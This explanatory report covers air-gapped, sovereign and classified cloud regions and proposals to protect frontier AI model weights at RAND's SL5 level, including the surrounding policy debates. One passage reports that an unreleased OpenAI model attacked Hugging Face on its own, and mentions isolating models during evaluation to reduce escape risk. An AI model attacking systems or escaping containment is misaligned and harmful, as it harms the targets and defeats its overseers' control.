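# Air-gapped and sovereign cloud regions as a model for frontier AI

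## What control planes, air gaps and sovereign regions are

An isolated cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud company runs apart from its ordinary service, with separate management systems, logins and staff. US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense keep secret work in such regions, and public bodies in Europe have begun to use a less isolated form that keeps their data under European control. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, have a related problem, because a finished model is a set of files and a thief who copies them has the model. Developers could build and run their models in an isolated region, or in something built like one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that AI companies and government partners helped to shape, proposes a network for developing models that has no outside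 connection. Training a model in such a place, at the scale that frontier models now need, would be much harder than running a finished one there, and whether anyone could do it is an open question.

### How a cloud carries out a request

A cloud company owns data centers and rents out the computers inside them. Customers use the computers remotely by sending requests over a network to the company's software, which has two parts. The control plane creates, configures, lists and deletes resources such as machines and disks, and the data plane does the customer's work once those resources exist. The terms come from networking, according to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A router's data plane moves packets of data by following rules that the control plane creates and distributes.

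Suppose an engineer wants a machine with eight AI chips. The engineer logs in, and the request goes to the identity system, the part of the control plane that checks users' credentials and permissions. On AWS this system is called Identity and Access Management (IAM). If the engineer is allowed to start that kind of machine, the rest of the control plane finds a physical computer with free capacity, connects it to the network, prepares a disk, issues the credentials the new machine will use with other services, and sets the firewall rules for incoming and outgoing traffic. The machine then starts, and the data plane takes over, running the engineer's program on the chips and reading and writing data on the disk.

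The control plane is much more complicated than the data plane, so AWS expects it to fail more often. AWS reported that attempts to launch new machines in its Northern Virginia region failed for about eight hours on October 20, 2025. A region that has to run alone needs its own working copy of all this machinery and people on hand who can repair it.

This arrangement also explains why attackers prize the control plane. According to AWS's *Appendix A*, the identity system's ordinary functions include creating roles, attaching permissions to them and changing passwords. An attacker who can do these things doesn't need to break into the customer's machine. They can create a new role, give it permission to read the customer's storage, and request the files. The storage service will send them because the role has valid permission. With the rest of the control plane, the attacker could also copy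 a disk that holds an AI model, attach the copy to their own machine, and loosen the firewall rules to get the model out.

Providers have narrowed this power somewhat. AWS builds its servers around security hardware called Nitro, and Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* (2026) claims that nobody, including AWS employees, can access customer data running on those servers. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture for AWS and found no mechanism for such access, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This design helps protect customers against a dishonest AWS technician, but not against an intruder whom the identity system mistakes for the customer. Encryption has the same weakness wherever the identity system also controls who may use the keys.

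### Regions, partitions and air gaps

A region is a group of data centers that a provider offers as one location. An AWS region consists of several sites, each with its own power, cooling and physical security, and far enough apart that a single accident should not disable them all. A customer that chooses a region chooses where its data is stored, but not necessarily where the systems that control access to it run. Mogull (2026) writes in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, an analysis for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that AWS's ordinary European regions rely on management systems in the United States and that some services, including IAM, are located only there. A German company could therefore keep all its files in Germany and still depend on American systems to change who may open them.

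The stronger boundary is the partition, a set of regions with its own accounts, identity system and control plane. According to AWS's *Partitions*, every AWS region belongs to exactly one partition, and each partition has an independent copy of the identity system, IAM. Credentials from one partition do not work in another, so a thief with an administrator's password for the ordinary commercial partition cannot use it to log in to the partition for US government customers. AWS's tools for copying data between regions also do not work across partitions.

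A partition separates software and logins, but it can still have an internet connection. Mogull notes that two partitions can exchange data over the internet, much as two unrelated companies can. Most partitions can do this, but those that hold classified information cannot.

An air-gapped region has no network connection of any kind to outside networks. For example, Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a set of hardware and software that runs on a customer's own premises without any link to Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how installers add software, since nobody can download it directly to the system. They download the files on a computer with internet access, copy them to a portable drive, carry the drive across, and compare a checksum (a short code computed from the files) to confirm that the files arrived unaltered.

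An air gap can enclose much more than one building. AWS offers customers of its Top Secret cloud dedicated high-bandwidth lines from their own premises, so an agency's analysts can work in the region from miles away. The agency's connected network is then also inside the gap and must stay off the internet as strictly as the region does.

### Three degrees of separation

The mildest degree of isolation is a restricted region on the open internet. The provider limits who can be a customer and who can work on the systems, but the region's network addresses are public. AWS GovCloud, which serves US government agencies and their contractors, is one example. AWS checks that each applicant is a US entity and lets only vetted US citizens administer the regions, but customers connect over the internet.

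GovCloud is more separate than this description suggests, since it is a partition with its own credentials and identity system. Its remaining tie to the ordinary cloud is that every GovCloud account is attached to a standard AWS account, which the customer uses to pay GovCloud bills and view usage reports.

A sovereign region also cuts this tie. It keeps its data, staff and legal entities within one jurisdiction and has a complete control plane of its own, usually with an internet connection. One example is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It has its own identity, billing and metering systems and a staff of EU residents. Amazon still owns the region but designed it to keep operating indefinitely if communication with the rest of the world broke down. In exceptional cases, some of its European employees can access a replica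 of the source code needed to maintain it.

AWS screens every GovCloud applicant but sets no special requirements for opening an account in the European cloud, which is looser in this respect. GovCloud's rules are meant to keep foreigners away from sensitive American data, while the European cloud's rules are meant to limit the control a foreign country could have over European data. Neither set of rules is designed specifically to prevent the theft of an AI model.

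The third degree is the air-gapped classified region, which a government has authorized to hold its secrets. AWS Top Secret, for example, is completely isolated, both physically and from other networks, and US citizens with security clearances support it around the clock. The isolation makes outside tools harder to use. Prowler, a program that checks cloud accounts for security faults, has no built-in way to scan AWS's classified partitions, so its users have to add the regions and services there by editing a file by hand.

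The names of these regions come from the US classification system. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, 2026), a post by the office that oversees the system. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a model that a company trains for its own purposes does not become classified merely because it is dangerous.

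### Weights, training and inference

The files worth stealing are the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, singles them out because they are the result of the chips, data and research that went into the model. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Someone could carry them out of a building on a few drives, but copying that much data out through a network gives defenders a chance to notice or block it.

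Training produces a model's weights by starting from more or less random numbers and adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast links between them. RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, where a GPU-year is one AI chip working for a year. Three thousand GPU-years would keep 10,000 chips busy for three to four months. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are several generations old, and frontier training has grown a great deal since.

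Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller body of examples, for example to teach it the vocabulary of a particular trade. An organization adapting a model to its own documents typically needs a small fraction of the original computing power, and hours or days instead of months. The later stages of a developer's own training can take much more computing power and time, and their chip and staffing needs should be grouped with those of frontier training.

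Inference means running the trained model to get answers. In 2024, RAND put its cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. The total bill can still be very large when a model has many users, but the work divides easily because one user's answer does not depend on another's. An operator can start with a few machines and add more as demand grows, which is not possible with a training run that needs its whole cluster from the start.

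Thiergart and colleagues point out that all three activities require systems with direct access to the weights. The activities differ in how many people need access to those systems. During training, engineers change the code, watch for faults, restart the run after failures and test intermediate versions of the model. Once the weights are final, an operator can put them behind a narrow interface that accepts questions and returns answers. Even fine-tuning can work this way, with customers supplying examples but never seeing the weights.

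Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that tighter interfaces could ease the conflict, since most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. Tighter interfaces help more with inference than with training, where part of the staff's job is to change the software that handles the weights.

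### RAND's five security levels

RAND also supplied the scale used in most discussion of this subject. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a system by the most capable attacker it can probably stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the attacker definitions and extend the scale to research ideas, which leak more easily than weights because people carry them in their heads.

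| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
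| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much a state cares about the target. According to RAND, the most capable countries can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year but reserve the largest kind for a handful of targets.

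RAND drew up a list of minimum measures for each level, and the higher lists overlap with the rules for government clouds. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, which GovCloud supports and which is the strictest tier of the US government's standard for unclassified cloud services. SL5 includes protection equivalent to the rules for the most tightly restricted Top Secret information, and a completely isolated network for storing weights not in production use. Each of these is one item on a long list, so a region that satisfies it may still fall well short of the level.

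In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If so, neither GovCloud nor the European Sovereign Cloud could reach SL5 by ordinary means, however good their staff and software, and only the air-gapped classified region starts from the right design. But the experts behind the scale disagreed widely about its upper end. Some believed that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

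## The main views on isolated clouds for frontier AI

An air gap may be the right starting point for SL5, but there are five main views on who should build the isolated facility, who should own it, and whether the protection is worth the cost. Some people hold more than one of these views, and some of the sharpest criticism of government-style isolation comes from a leader of the effort to reach SL5.

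### Preparing isolated facilities now

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for isolation in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and thought the leading labs were protecting their secrets no better than an ordinary startup would. He called for training and running models in air-gapped data centers with the physical security of a military base. Research staff would pass government-style vetting and work in sealed rooms like those used for classified material. He doubted that companies could manage this without the government, and predicted some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028.

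Aschenbrenner also responded to the complaint that security slows research. He argued that a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown on its own loses ground to its rivals, but if every American company accepts it, the country gives up 10 percent of its speed to protect a lead that a single theft could erase.

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft SL5 standard, has since turned much of this program into engineering requirements. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's mission as giving US labs the "optionality" to reach SL5, meaning a lab could reach it within three to six months of choosing to. The target date is 2028 or 2029. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier labs.

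The argument for starting early is that some measures take years to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues limited their first draft to measures that an organization must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. A company can rewrite software quickly, but chipmakers need years to develop new security features, and customers can't influence those features after the design stage. They expect the need to become acute when a lab comes close to automating AI research, which OpenAI has said it expects by 2028. A model that can do such research may be more valuable to its developer for internal use than as a product, and very valuable to a foreign state.

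In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers, Thiergart (2025) argued that isolation would still matter if China caught up and had little left to steal, because sabotage would then be the main danger. If two countries are even when AI research begins to speed itself up, a few weeks of damage to one side's systems could decide the race. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded that neither the labs nor existing data centers could stop a capable state from stealing weights.

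Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, proposed a national sprint toward SL5 in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nevo doesn't expect the market to deliver this security, because a company bears only part of the harm from a break-in. Its peacetime profits don't suffer, for example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in a future war. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore wants the White House to coordinate two to three years of work on chips, software, vetting and buildings. The government would develop the tools without forcing anyone to use them immediately.

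Construction would proceed in stages. Government agencies would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert existing sites. The Defense or Energy Department would then support small pilot sites that run models but don't pretrain them (pretraining is the long first stage of training). These sites would test equipment and train staff, and could protect a model that proved, after training, too important to leave where it was. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

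In August 2026 IFP recommended such a pilot again, this time citing RAND's estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face on its own, and IFP also wants an isolated cluster so that evaluators can test such models with less risk of escape.

The same month, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out an SL5 design that RAND thinks builders could carry out today with proven technology. It relies on data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. This is a notable advance on RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it applies only to inference. Because the software would be fixed and connections few, RAND recommends these centers for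 national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they would not suit most other uses.

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich add an argument from the construction boom in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Companies are building AI data centers at an unprecedented rate, and security features are cheaper and simpler to include from the start than to add later. Some are impossible to add later. Their report, which draws on 21 experts, recommends four policies:

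- a security standard written for AI data centers, starting from current best practice and rising to protection against the most capable states
- public funding for neglected defenses, such as protection against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions
- a system for companies and governments to share information about break-ins and near misses
- a shift away from Chinese suppliers for key components

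*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) explains that ordinary security rules fit AI data centers badly because monitoring tools that work on an office network may not keep up with the traffic in an AI cluster, and shutting machines down to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

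None of these proposals settles whether a company could refuse. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the federal government to treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four arrangements: binding standards for all high-risk developers, security conditions for selling to the federal government, certification run by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. They rated only binding standards highly for security, but also judged them the heaviest burden on industry. They did not recommend one arrangement, because the choice depends on how much harm one expects from frontier AI.

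### Enlarging the regions that already exist

Cloud providers can reply that they already run government-grade isolated facilities, so these need not wait until 2028. AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its Secret region in 2017, and has since added a second region at each level. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to expand these regions and GovCloud.

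Amazon presents the regions as a full cloud for AI. Its list of services includes SageMaker for training and customizing models, Bedrock for running them, Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude, and chips from Amazon and Nvidia. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said the investment "removes the technology barriers that have held government back". On this view, the regions mainly need more buildings and chips. Google makes a similar offer to customers who want an isolated cloud on their own premises.

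The providers' strongest argument is experience. A new SL5 facility will need a control plane that works in isolation, a safe way to bring in software and a staff with the right clearances. AWS has had all of these for years, and government officials have already authorized its isolated regions. There is also demand. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) calls air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity and cites concerns about data sovereignty, security and privacy when organizations use models over the internet.

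But Amazon is offering this capacity to government customers, not to an AI company that wants somewhere safe to train its next model. An intelligence agency wants to keep its questions and documents secret, and it can do that with a model that many other people also use. A frontier developer wants to protect the model itself from the start of training. Enlarging today's regions would clearly help the agency, but the providers have so far made a much weaker case that it would help the developer.

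### Ownership by a foreign company

European critics of American clouds think who owns a cloud matters more than where it is. In a February 2025 essay, *It is no longer safe to move our governments and societies to US clouds*, the Dutch technologist Bert Hubert called such moves madness given what the American president was saying. He thought the legal assurances behind them had lost their force. A month later, in what became known as the EuroStack letter, a broad group of European technology companies and associations asked the European Commission for rules to steer public buyers toward European suppliers.

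The argument applies even to a region as separate as the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, because Amazon owns it and writes its software, and American authorities can give orders to Amazon. The region might keep running if Amazon cut it off, since Amazon designed it to, but its European staff would then have to maintain an enormous body of code they did not write. New services and chips would presumably stop arriving. An air gap would not remove this dependence, because an isolated region still needs updates from outside.

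In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could interrupt access to American AI. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a license to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

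Rasser writes about American policy and doesn't discuss sovereign clouds, and the law is unsettled on whether export rules cover a foreigner's use of a model on American servers. Still, the episode supports the European worry and extends it to model developers, because the order went to the company that made the model rather than to a cloud provider. A European ministry could therefore own its cloud region outright and still lose the model it runs there, unless the region held a copy of the weights and the ministry could lawfully keep using them.

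### The price of isolation

Some objections to isolation concern its effects on staffing and research. Thiergart, who wants SL5 as soon as possible, said in the same 2025 talk that the usual government methods would not suit AI companies. US clearances take too long, and dividing research into sealed compartments, as secret programs do, would reduce productivity too much. Many technical staff are not US citizens, and few frontier engineers would agree to live beside a data center in the desert. The SL5 Task Force has tried to avoid these problems by designing its own vetting system and secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, but its draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without the government.

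Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, made the same point about talent in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), saying that if the government told top engineers to live in rural North Dakota, they would go and work at a startup. Nevo replied in the same article that most work in a lab does not require direct access to the frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

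Nevo's reply is convincing for weights but much less so for research ideas, which far more people need to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting ideas against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They don't say which ideas deserve this treatment and leave each organization to weigh an idea's value against the burden of protecting it. A company that wanted to protect the methods behind its next model would have to restrict many researchers whom it could leave alone if it were protecting only its weights.

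Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Aschenbrenner's argument for a shared slowdown does not fully resolve this concern, because a rule that slows a large company by a tenth might stop a small one altogether.

Other critics worry more about government control than about speed. The government would be the landlord of Nevo's full-scale facilities, and in a classified region it also decides who gets a clearance. According to Rasser, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company sought limits on how its models would be used, and a senior official publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser does not claim that the June order was retaliation, but says that such decisions are now vulnerable to politics and personality. A developer whose only training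 cluster was in a government building would find it even harder to refuse a government demand.

A government-led AI project has had official support. A congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI in 2024, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks such nuclear comparisons are misdirecting policy. For her, the useful part of the comparison is its warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with these dangers, so her argument counts against concentrated private power as well as public power.

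IFP has a similar concern that a leading company that automated its research could develop models far ahead of those available to everyone else and gain a great deal of economic or political power. An isolated facility might make this harder for outsiders to notice. IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

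Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, adds that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. An air gap can limit who can copy a model, but it doesn't settle who should be allowed to use it or for what. A government could cite the security of its facility while leaving those questions unanswered.

### Keeping the operator out with hardware

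All the arrangements described so far require trusting whoever runs the data center. Supporters of confidential computing prefer chips that prevent the operator from reading the weights. OpenAI asked for this in its May 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached an AI chip, and each chip to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a stolen copy would be useless on any other machine.

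In the first step, called attestation, the chip sends the owner of the weights a signed statement of what it is and which software it is running. The owner, or a service acting for the owner, checks the statement against a list of approved hardware and software. If it matches, the service releases a key that only that chip can use, and the chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory. A technician with full control of the surrounding computer would see only encrypted data. So would an intruder who had taken over the cloud's control plane, as long as the intruder could not also reach the key service.

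Denying a cloud provider's staff access to customers' data appeals to people who distrust clouds for different reasons. A developer could rent chips from a competitor, and a European agency could use an American cloud, without exposing its data to those staff. This might also prevent harms that vetting can't, because even an honest, well-vetted technician may make a mistake or give in to blackmail.

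The security company OPAQUE published an open standard along these lines in September 2026, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Thiergart and colleagues also want much stronger hardware protection, but they find that today's commercial AI chips fall short of what SL5 requires. The case for relying on hardware alone therefore depends partly on chips that are not yet for sale.

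### Which views can go together

Preparing facilities now is compatible with relying on better hardware. The draft SL5 standard includes both, and Nevo's sprint would fund secure buildings as well as research on confidential computing. People disagree about whether good enough chips could ever replace the air gap and the vetted staff. The SL5 Task Force treats such chips as one layer of security among several.

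Enlarging existing regions is also compatible with preparing for SL5. The Task Force plans to map its requirements onto the Defense Department's rules for clouds that hold Secret information, and a provider could then see how much it still had to add. These groups also talk to one another. In July 2026, NIST (2026) listed Thiergart, RAND researchers, an AWS engineer, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise engineers who work on confidential computing on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security. The AWS talk, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", was billed as comparing security patterns in AI and high-performance computing.

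People who fear the burden of isolation can accept some preparation for it, which is why the Task Force and Nevo both speak of optionality. A lab could design its buildings for SL5 and keep working as usual until the danger justified isolation. But someone must pay for the buildings in advance, and researchers used to open collaboration would have only a few months to adjust.

European critics could welcome an isolated region if a European organization owned and maintained it. They object to an American owner, such as Amazon, because it could read a customer's data or end the service. Hardware protection could prevent only the first, and the chips would probably still come from an American company.

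The sharpest conflict is between Nevo's government-owned facilities and the fear of government control. The draft SL5 standard would partly resolve this by letting a company's own security chief approve facilities and by replacing government clearances with private ones. That would limit the government's role, but it could weaken vetting and leave companies to judge their own work.

Six disagreements remain:

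- Providers regard a region with its own control plane and staff as separate from their ordinary cloud, while European critics think that shared code and updates still tie the two together.
- Advocates of SL5 expect a determined state to get at people, suppliers and chips even behind an air gap, so they doubt that existing government authorizations are enough for frontier weights.
- Nevo would have the US government own the largest facilities, the draft SL5 standard leaves their approval to companies, and European critics want European owners.
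- Amazon presents capacity as something that money can add to existing regions, while Nevo expects SL5 facilities of full size to need a separate national program.
- RAND and Nevo would begin with inference, whereas the SL5 Task Force wants to bring training behind the air gap as well.
- Nevo thinks the strictest rules need affect only small groups, while Ball and others expect them to drive away the people who build the models.

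## How classified regions are separated from the provider's ordinary cloud

AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell clouds to the US government for classified work. A break-in at a provider's ordinary cloud does not by itself give access to its classified one. But the two run much of the same software, and the classified cloud needs regular updates from engineers on the internet-connected side.

### What the three companies offer

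AWS says its first Top Secret region was the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Its second Top Secret region is more than 1,000 miles away, so an agency can keep working if a disaster disables one of them. The second Secret region is much newer, and AWS announced it at its re:Invent conference in 2025.

Microsoft has three regions for Secret information, more than 500 miles apart, according to its *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503*. Route Fifty's *Microsoft unwraps top secret cloud* (2021) reports that Microsoft's Top Secret cloud became generally available in August 2021. The Top Secret cloud started with just over 60 services, when the Secret cloud had 73.

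Google's air-gapped product can run on a customer's premises, and Google also runs it for agencies in its own data centers. *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025) announced that the product could now hold the Defense Department's Secret information. It already had a Top Secret authorization. Google also makes a rugged, portable version that can work indefinitely without a connection.

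The table lists two kinds of approval. ICD 503 is the intelligence agencies' process for approving computer systems, and Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's standard for clouds that hold Secret information.

| Offering | Available | Approval | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret | 2014 | ICD 503 | Two regions |
| AWS Secret | 2017 | Impact Level 6, ICD 503 | Two regions |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | June 2026 | Impact Level 6 | One of the AWS Secret regions |
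| Azure Government Secret | By August 2021 | Impact Level 6, ICD 503 | Three regions |
| Azure Government Top Secret | August 2021 | ICD 503 | Several regions |
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Impact Level 6 since May 2025 | Impact Level 6, Top Secret | Customer's premises or Google's data centers |

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry is the offering closest to what an AI company might want. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported its launch on June 30. Defense contractors with classified programs have generally had to build and maintain their own secure computer rooms. The new service lets them run their own classified systems in AWS's eastern Secret region instead.

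To use AWS's classified cloud for contractors, an organization must belong to the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government protects classified information held by companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must approve the customer's system, and AWS then helps set up a private line from the customer's existing secure site. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use the service. Amazon claims that a new classified environment now takes days to set up rather than months. It is offering up to $20 million in credits to attract other contractors. Microsoft's Secret cloud also accepts cleared contractors, according to *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a guide from the reseller Carahsoft.

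To use a classified region, a frontier developer would have to join the security program, and its work would have to be classified. A company's own model normally isn't classified, so a developer training its next commercial product has no obvious way to get access, though one training a model under a classified contract might qualify.

### From the building to the staff

Microsoft keeps both of its classified clouds in facilities accredited under ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for places that hold their most sensitive information. The standard includes rules for construction, alarms, locks and soundproofing. The clouds also have their own fiber, separate from the commercial network, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021).

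A classified region is connected to other networks. Agencies already on the government's classified networks can reach Azure Government Secret directly through them, and others can lease private lines. The region's security therefore depends partly on how well other organizations run those connected networks.

The next layer of separation is accounts, which AWS divides by partition. Software that AWS publishes for programmers lists four isolated partitions, including one for Europe. The Secret and Top Secret regions are in different partitions, so a login stolen from the Secret region would not work in Top Secret, and neither would one from the commercial cloud.

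Companies often link accounts within one cloud by creating a role in one account that people from another can assume. Such links would weaken the separation between accounts, and AWS does not allow them between GovCloud and standard accounts, even though both are on the internet. A classified region has no network connection to the ordinary cloud, so the link would not work there anyway.

Names and certificates also separate classified regions from the ordinary cloud, though less obviously. When a program contacts a cloud service, it looks up the service's name in a directory and then checks a certificate, a signed file that confirms the server's identity. Most computers come with a list of public authorities whose signatures they accept. According to Red Hat's *Installing a cluster on AWS into a Secret or Top Secret Region*, services in the classified regions have names under US government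 domains, and customers must load a special set of certificates before their software can communicate with AWS. In Top Secret regions, customers cannot publish names in a public directory.

A separate set of certificates limits the damage from a failure outside the region. If a criminal tricked a public certificate authority into issuing a certificate for a fake AWS server, machines that accept only certificates from the region's own authorities would reject it. The arrangement also makes more work for customers. Red Hat does not publish a ready-made copy of its operating system for these regions, so customers upload their own and write the installation settings by hand.

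Security logs also have to be useful without outside help. Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists audit logging, monitoring, alerts and intrusion detection among the parts the Defense Department has authorized, alongside a local certificate authority and local key storage. In an ordinary cloud, the provider can compare events across a huge number of customers. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* reported that the company received more than 8 trillion signals a day. Microsoft can send warnings based on these signals into a classified region, but its central team can't watch the region live, so the people inside have to notice intruders themselves.

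The last layer of separation is the staff. Cleared US citizens run Azure Government Secret and support AWS Top Secret. Not all government clouds are staffed this way. ProPublica found that Microsoft had for years used staff in China to help maintain its Government Community Cloud, which holds sensitive but unclassified information for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The US government's cloud program had approved that service for data whose loss would cause serious harm.

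### Who runs Google's version

Google's air-gapped product has a local control plane, which includes the identity system. Google says the product can stay disconnected permanently and never needs a connection to Google Cloud or the internet to manage its infrastructure, services or tools.

A white paper from Google (2025) divides the work among three roles:

- The infrastructure operator is the highest-level administrator and runs the system from day to day. This can be Google, a third party the customer trusts, or the customer itself.
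- The platform administrator works for the customer, manages users and permissions, and is the only administrator who can grant access to the customer's data.
- The application operator also works for the customer, and builds and runs programs within the platform administrator's rules.

If the customer were running an AI model, the application operator would load the weights and keep the service working. The platform administrator would decide who else could open the weight files. The infrastructure operator would maintain the machines that store the files but would have no permission to read them. Google makes this operator responsible for installing hardware, patching and upgrading software, monitoring security logs and responding to incidents.

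The split protects the customer from an infrastructure operator who follows the rules. It is weaker against one who doesn't, because that operator helps maintain the software that enforces the rules. Google adds some protection by letting customers manage their own encryption keys, storing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and requiring privileged staff in the operations center to log in with a physical token. A customer that distrusts Google can give the infrastructure role to someone else, but it would still be running software that Google wrote.

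### How an update gets in

If Google engineers find a flaw in the storage software, they write a fix on the company's ordinary network, and a build system turns the source code into a program that customers can install. Google says it verifies that its programs come from the expected source code, scans for malware, and keeps records of where software and hardware have been. Its product checks that a program is authorized before running it.

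The fix then has to be moved into the air-gapped region. According to Google's white paper, the public cloud's only function for the air-gapped product is to supply software through a cross-domain transfer, a controlled transfer between networks of different classification. The simplest such transfer uses the portable drive and checksum described earlier.

AWS has a faster method for its own regions, called Diode. The sender puts the files in AWS storage, and Diode delivers them to the other side under rules the government has approved. According to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), Diode at that time controlled data going into classified regions, and companies could use it only to supply the US government with data or services.

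Programmers at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, used to burn files onto CDs and carry them to classified machines (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*). They can now use an AWS transfer system to move software from an unclassified development environment to a Secret one.

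Once the fix arrives, staff inside the region install it. On Google's system, the infrastructure operator does this. Customers bring in their own software in a similar way. Red Hat tells customers without internet access to keep a local store of installation files and refresh it before each update. Some development also happens on the classified side. Amazon's Dedicated Cloud team both builds and deploys tools on air-gapped networks, according to *Security on a global scale*, a recruitment page.

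Microsoft encourages customers to "build low and deploy high", which means writing a program in an unclassified cloud and then moving it to a classified one. This works only if the two clouds behave alike, so providers have a strong reason to keep the software in both as similar as they can.

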